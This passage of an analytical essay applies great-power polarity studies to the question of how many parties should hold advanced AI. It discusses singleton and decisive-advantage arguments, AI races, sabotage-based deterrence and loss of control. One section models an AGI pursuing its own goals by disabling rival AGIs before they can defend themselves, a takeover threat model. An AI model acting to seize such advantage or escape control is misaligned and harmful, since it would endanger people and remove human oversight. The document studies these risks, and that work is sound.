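With more sides, there were more chances for somebody to attack, and each player was also more likely to attack. About 49% of players attacked in the two-sided games and 62% in the three-sided ones. Deutsch and Singer would have expected each power to become less dangerous to any one rival as the number of rivals grew.

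The increase in war was 13 games out of 80, however, and six of those came from Sonnet, which never started a war in the basic two-sided game. The other three models fought in 52 of their 60 two-sided games, so their number of wars could not rise much.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that the results apply to states, and the rules leave out most of what theorists think a third power does. Attacks had no specific target, so a third player couldn't join the victim, side with the attacker or mediate. A third player that stayed out also got the worst result, whereas a real third power can gain by letting two rivals exhaust each other. Players could send messages only in two-sided games, where messages made war much less common. The experiment therefore can't show whether three sides that can talk would fight more often than two that can't.

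## What has been argued for few or many holders of advanced AI

Most arguments about how many parties should hold advanced AI draw on the history of great powers, usually a single episode such as the Cold War or the American atomic monopoly. Few writers use the statistical studies. The American think tank CNAS, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), says that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention.

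### One dominant agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank). He used "singleton" for a world in which one agent, such as an AI system, a government or a world body, makes the final decisions. Bostrom thought that a project which reached superintelligence well ahead of its rivals and improved quickly could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

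Whether a singleton would be good depends on its goals, but Bostrom also saw dangers in having many competitors. They might skimp on safety to stay ahead and waste resources arming against each other. Because software is cheap to copy, competition could push wages down to the cost of running another machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on. One competitor might also pull ahead later, so a world with many holders could still end up with one.

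Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, all of recorded history has been multipolar, including the 1990s.

The case for a singleton therefore assumes that ending anarchy would end great wars. Studies of polarity can't test this because they all compare systems of separate states. Large empires are the closest parallel, and they are not very reassuring. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 killed perhaps 20 million people in China, which then had about a third of the world's population under one government. The rebellion doesn't appear in lists of wars between states because it was a civil war.

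### An American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar case for a government in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He thinks superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever leads, so the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead". They could use part of that lead to make AI safe, then negotiate limits on its spread from a position of strength.

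His argument assumes that one power far ahead of the rest keeps the peace, as Wohlforth claimed. The record since 1991 supports this only for war between great powers. It also offers little evidence about how a country gets that far ahead of a nuclear-armed rival that is trying to keep up. The United States gained its post-Cold War lead because the Soviet Union collapsed, so no rival had to decide whether to attack before the United States pulled too far ahead.

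Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't start a preventive war while the United States is pulling ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want a safety agreement once it had won, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

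Other critics doubt that winning the race would bring American hegemony. A hegemon needs allies, trade, and institutions that other countries accept, as well as superior weapons. Even in the 1990s, the United States couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. If it lost its allies while winning the race, it might be able to enforce AI safety abroad only through military threats. Its lead might also push other countries to ally against it.

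The historical record supports the first half of this critique better than the second. The small states Monteiro describes defied the United States repeatedly, but the balancing coalition that Waltz and Layne predicted did not form in the 1990s. The limits of American influence after 1991 are also a poor guide to the limits a holder of superintelligence would face, if superintelligence would allow complete domination. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions that premise, arguing that AI development has no finish line and no single threshold that makes its owner all-powerful. If so, the usual limits on great powers would still apply, but there would be much less reason to race.

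### How likely is a single winner?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out whether one superintelligence would end up alone. In their model, the first AGI to pursue its own goals wants to disable any rival that could later stop it, and the second wants to set up a defence in time. Let *L* be the lag between them, *A* the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack, and *D* the time needed to set up a defence. The first AGI wins outright if

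*A* < *L* + *D*.

The model assumes that both AGIs take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so this time cancels out. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't by itself help the second AGI.

In one example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack averages 6 and a defence averages 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag averages 15, an attack averages 30 and a defence averages 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

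They give two reasons to expect a single winner. The first comes from computer security. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker found. The advantage may move to the defender if both sides spend much more, because a defender that finds nearly every flaw leaves the attacker little to use.

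The second is the lag between the first project to reach AGI and the next, which depends on how many projects are close behind the leader. If four projects reach AGI at random times over five years, the average lag is 12 months. With 19 projects it is three months. More developers therefore make it more likely that several AGIs survive, although three months is still ample time for an attack that takes days.

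The model assumes a successful attack permanently disables any rival without a defence, which is doubtful for nuclear states because they can already retaliate. It also assumes the leader attacks early, but the historical evidence for this is weak. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years of atomic monopoly, and the strongest power started only two of the nine wars in Motin's three-power systems. But an AI system might have less reason to hold back than the American government did, since it would have no voters or allies to answer to. Several AIs that could bind themselves to a joint plan might also act as one, so the number of survivors would matter less.

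### Why several might be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals fit with human ones, then humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome with a single AGI. With a large number of AGIs, about a tenth would be aligned. Even unaligned AIs might find people useful as partners, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

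The advantage depends on how many aligned AIs people would need, and on whether AIs tend to be aligned or misaligned together. The table shows the results for ten AGIs.

| Chance that enough AGIs are aligned | Each turns out independently | All turn out the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One AGI | 10% | 10% |
| Ten AGIs, and one aligned AGI is enough | 65% | 10% |
| Ten AGIs, and people need three | 7% | 10% |

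If one friendly AGI among ten is enough to keep people safe, having many AGIs is much safer than having one. If it takes three, having many is slightly less safe. And if every developer uses similar methods, the AGIs may well all share the same fault, in which case ten would be no safer than one.

The comparison with small states assumes that weak parties do better when there are several strong ones. Monteiro's account of small states left without a patron gives this some support. But several great powers can also agree to divide a weak state, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland between 1772 and 1795, leaving no Polish state. Most studies of polarity count wars and don't measure whether small states survive, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

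Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several AIs to one, but they accept that people could be the civilian casualties of a long war between AIs. They write that if such wars are likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. Wayman's finding that large wars were about twice as frequent in multipolar years is therefore a problem for their view, though it comes from wars that states fought with armies.

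### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no state should win the race to superintelligence. In their view, a state close to building it threatens its rivals, because it may dominate them if it controls the AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if the state loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, for example by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or by damaging a data centre. If every leading state expects this, none has much to gain from trying for a monopoly. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

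Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that superpowers would be unlikely to do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone plans for them, so governments should try to make them less dangerous.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI research differs greatly from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody attacks, because each side threatens to punish an attack after it happens. A state that threatens sabotage is threatening to attack first, in response to research, which is a form of preventive war, or at least a small version of one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing this kind of threat have sometimes started preventive wars.

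The threat also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies would detect a rival that was close 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about one that wasn't 10% of the time. Only about 30% of alarms would then be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that wasn't close.

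Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see deterrence as promising because it could slow both sides down, but they think it would only delay AI. They also worry about escalation, because if companies and governments protect their data centres well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left and the situation would be much less stable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the proposal as a whole.

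States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes held back. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States let China test its first bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over research that looks harmless from outside. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

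The proposal is modeled on the peace between the two Cold War superpowers. The studies support this model only weakly, because the Cold War is a single case and nobody can separate the effect of having two powers from that of nuclear weapons. The most relevant earlier evidence is discouraging, because in each of Copeland's three bipolar cases a state that feared being overtaken started a major war.

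More holders would probably make sabotage more dangerous. Two holders watching each other have two chances of a mistaken attack, and five have 20. If each holder has a 1% chance a year of attacking a given rival by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken attack is 2% with two holders and 18% with five. It would also be harder to tell who was responsible, because a victim among five holders would have four suspects instead of one. A holder might then risk sabotage because it expects another to be blamed.

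### The three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object mainly to racing, and their argument depends less on the number of holders. They warn that a country that races might lose the race, provoke a war, or build an AI that nobody controls. They consider the last risk the worst because every country would lose.

The first two risks are old and rely on findings about power shifts and arms races. Organski and Kugler's work on overtaking and Sample's work on arms races moderately support these findings, but neither shows that a race among five competitors would be worse than a race between two.

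Loss of control has no historical parallel, but the number of holders could matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues point to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party decides for everyone. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe and releasing it. The chance of a release is then 5% with one holder, 23% with five, and 40% with ten. A shared safety test would lower the risk, but holders that race in secret are unlikely to share one.

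The strongest argument for racing anyway is that a rival may already be racing, so stopping would give it the lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has loosened its own limits on chip exports to China. This evidence is mostly public, though, and a government that was racing would have reason to hide that it was. As a fallback, they propose that states share methods for keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This wouldn't require trust, because each country gains if its rival keeps control of its AI.

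### Rivalry as a route to agreement

*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* is a 2026 article from African Futures and Innovation, a programme at a South African research institute. It argues that the United States and China are close to parity in AI, and that they probably need parity before they will agree to govern the technology. Its evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States used them in 1945, when no other country had any. After the Soviet Union caught up, the threat of mutual destruction prevented their use, and the two countries later built a system of treaties and inspections.

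The dates fit this account poorly. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, when the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. During the Cuban missile crisis it had more than seven times as many. In those years each superpower could do the other terrible harm, which does not require parity. The claim about monopoly rests on one war, and the United States did not use the bomb again in the four years between that war and the first Soviet test.

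Most studies of pairs of states also find that equally matched states fight more often than unequal ones. The argument could still hold if advanced AI deters war as nuclear weapons do, but whether it will is still unclear. Even a lag of seven months, which African Futures and Innovation treats as parity, could be a large gap if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

African Futures and Innovation doesn't favour a large number of holders either. It wants to end the release of powerful models that anyone can download and modify, so that someone can switch off a dangerous model. In effect, it argues for two strong governments with firm control over a few companies, which is closer to Waltz's view than to Deutsch and Singer's.

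### What a count of wars leaves out

All of these writers compare war with other dangers. A single holder of advanced AI might prevent every war and still govern terribly for centuries. Aschenbrenner himself fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* discusses whether American dominance would be good even if the country achieved it without a disaster.

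Most studies of polarity would miss this harm because they count wars and battle deaths. China's famine of 1959–1961, which government policy largely caused, killed about 30 million people by many estimates, more than died in battle in the Second World War. A study of wars between great powers would still count those years as peaceful.

A simple calculation can compare the risk of war among many holders with the risk of permanent bad rule under one. Suppose that a world with many holders has a 0.1% chance each year of a war that ends civilisation. Over 100 years, the chance of such a war is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Suppose also that a single holder would prevent that war but might impose permanent bad rule, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Many holders are then worse only if the chance of permanent bad rule under one holder is below about 9.5%.

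The 0.1% is invented, and the answer changes a great deal with the yearly risk and with how long the world of many holders lasts:

| Yearly chance of a civilisation-ending war | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |

Each figure is the break-even chance of permanent bad rule. Someone who expects many holders to compete for 20 years before reaching a binding agreement should accept a much smaller risk of bad rule than someone who expects them to compete for 500 years.

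If permanent bad rule is only half as bad as the end of civilisation, the 9.5% threshold doubles to 19%. If the two are equally bad but a world of many holders also had a 5% chance of ending in permanent bad rule, the threshold would be about 14%. These figures all rest on the strong assumption that other risks are equal. The unilateralist's curse suggests that a world with many holders is more likely to lose control of an AI, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that people are more likely to survive misaligned AIs if there are several of them.

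The historical record supplies neither input. Clauset's work gives a figure for the war risk only by extrapolation. He put the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% a century, and his power law implies that about 9% of such wars would be a hundred times deadlier. Together these give roughly a 5% chance per century of a war with more than 1.6 billion battle deaths. No recorded war comes anywhere near that size, so nothing in the data shows that the pattern continues that far. The estimate also pools wars from every kind of system, so it can't show how the risk would change with the number of holders.

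The chance of permanent bad rule is even harder to estimate, because no past government has been permanent or free of rivals. Tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, when soldiers or officials stopped obeying, or when another state defeated them, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany twelve years after Hitler took power. A single holder with a loyal AI workforce might not face any of these threats.
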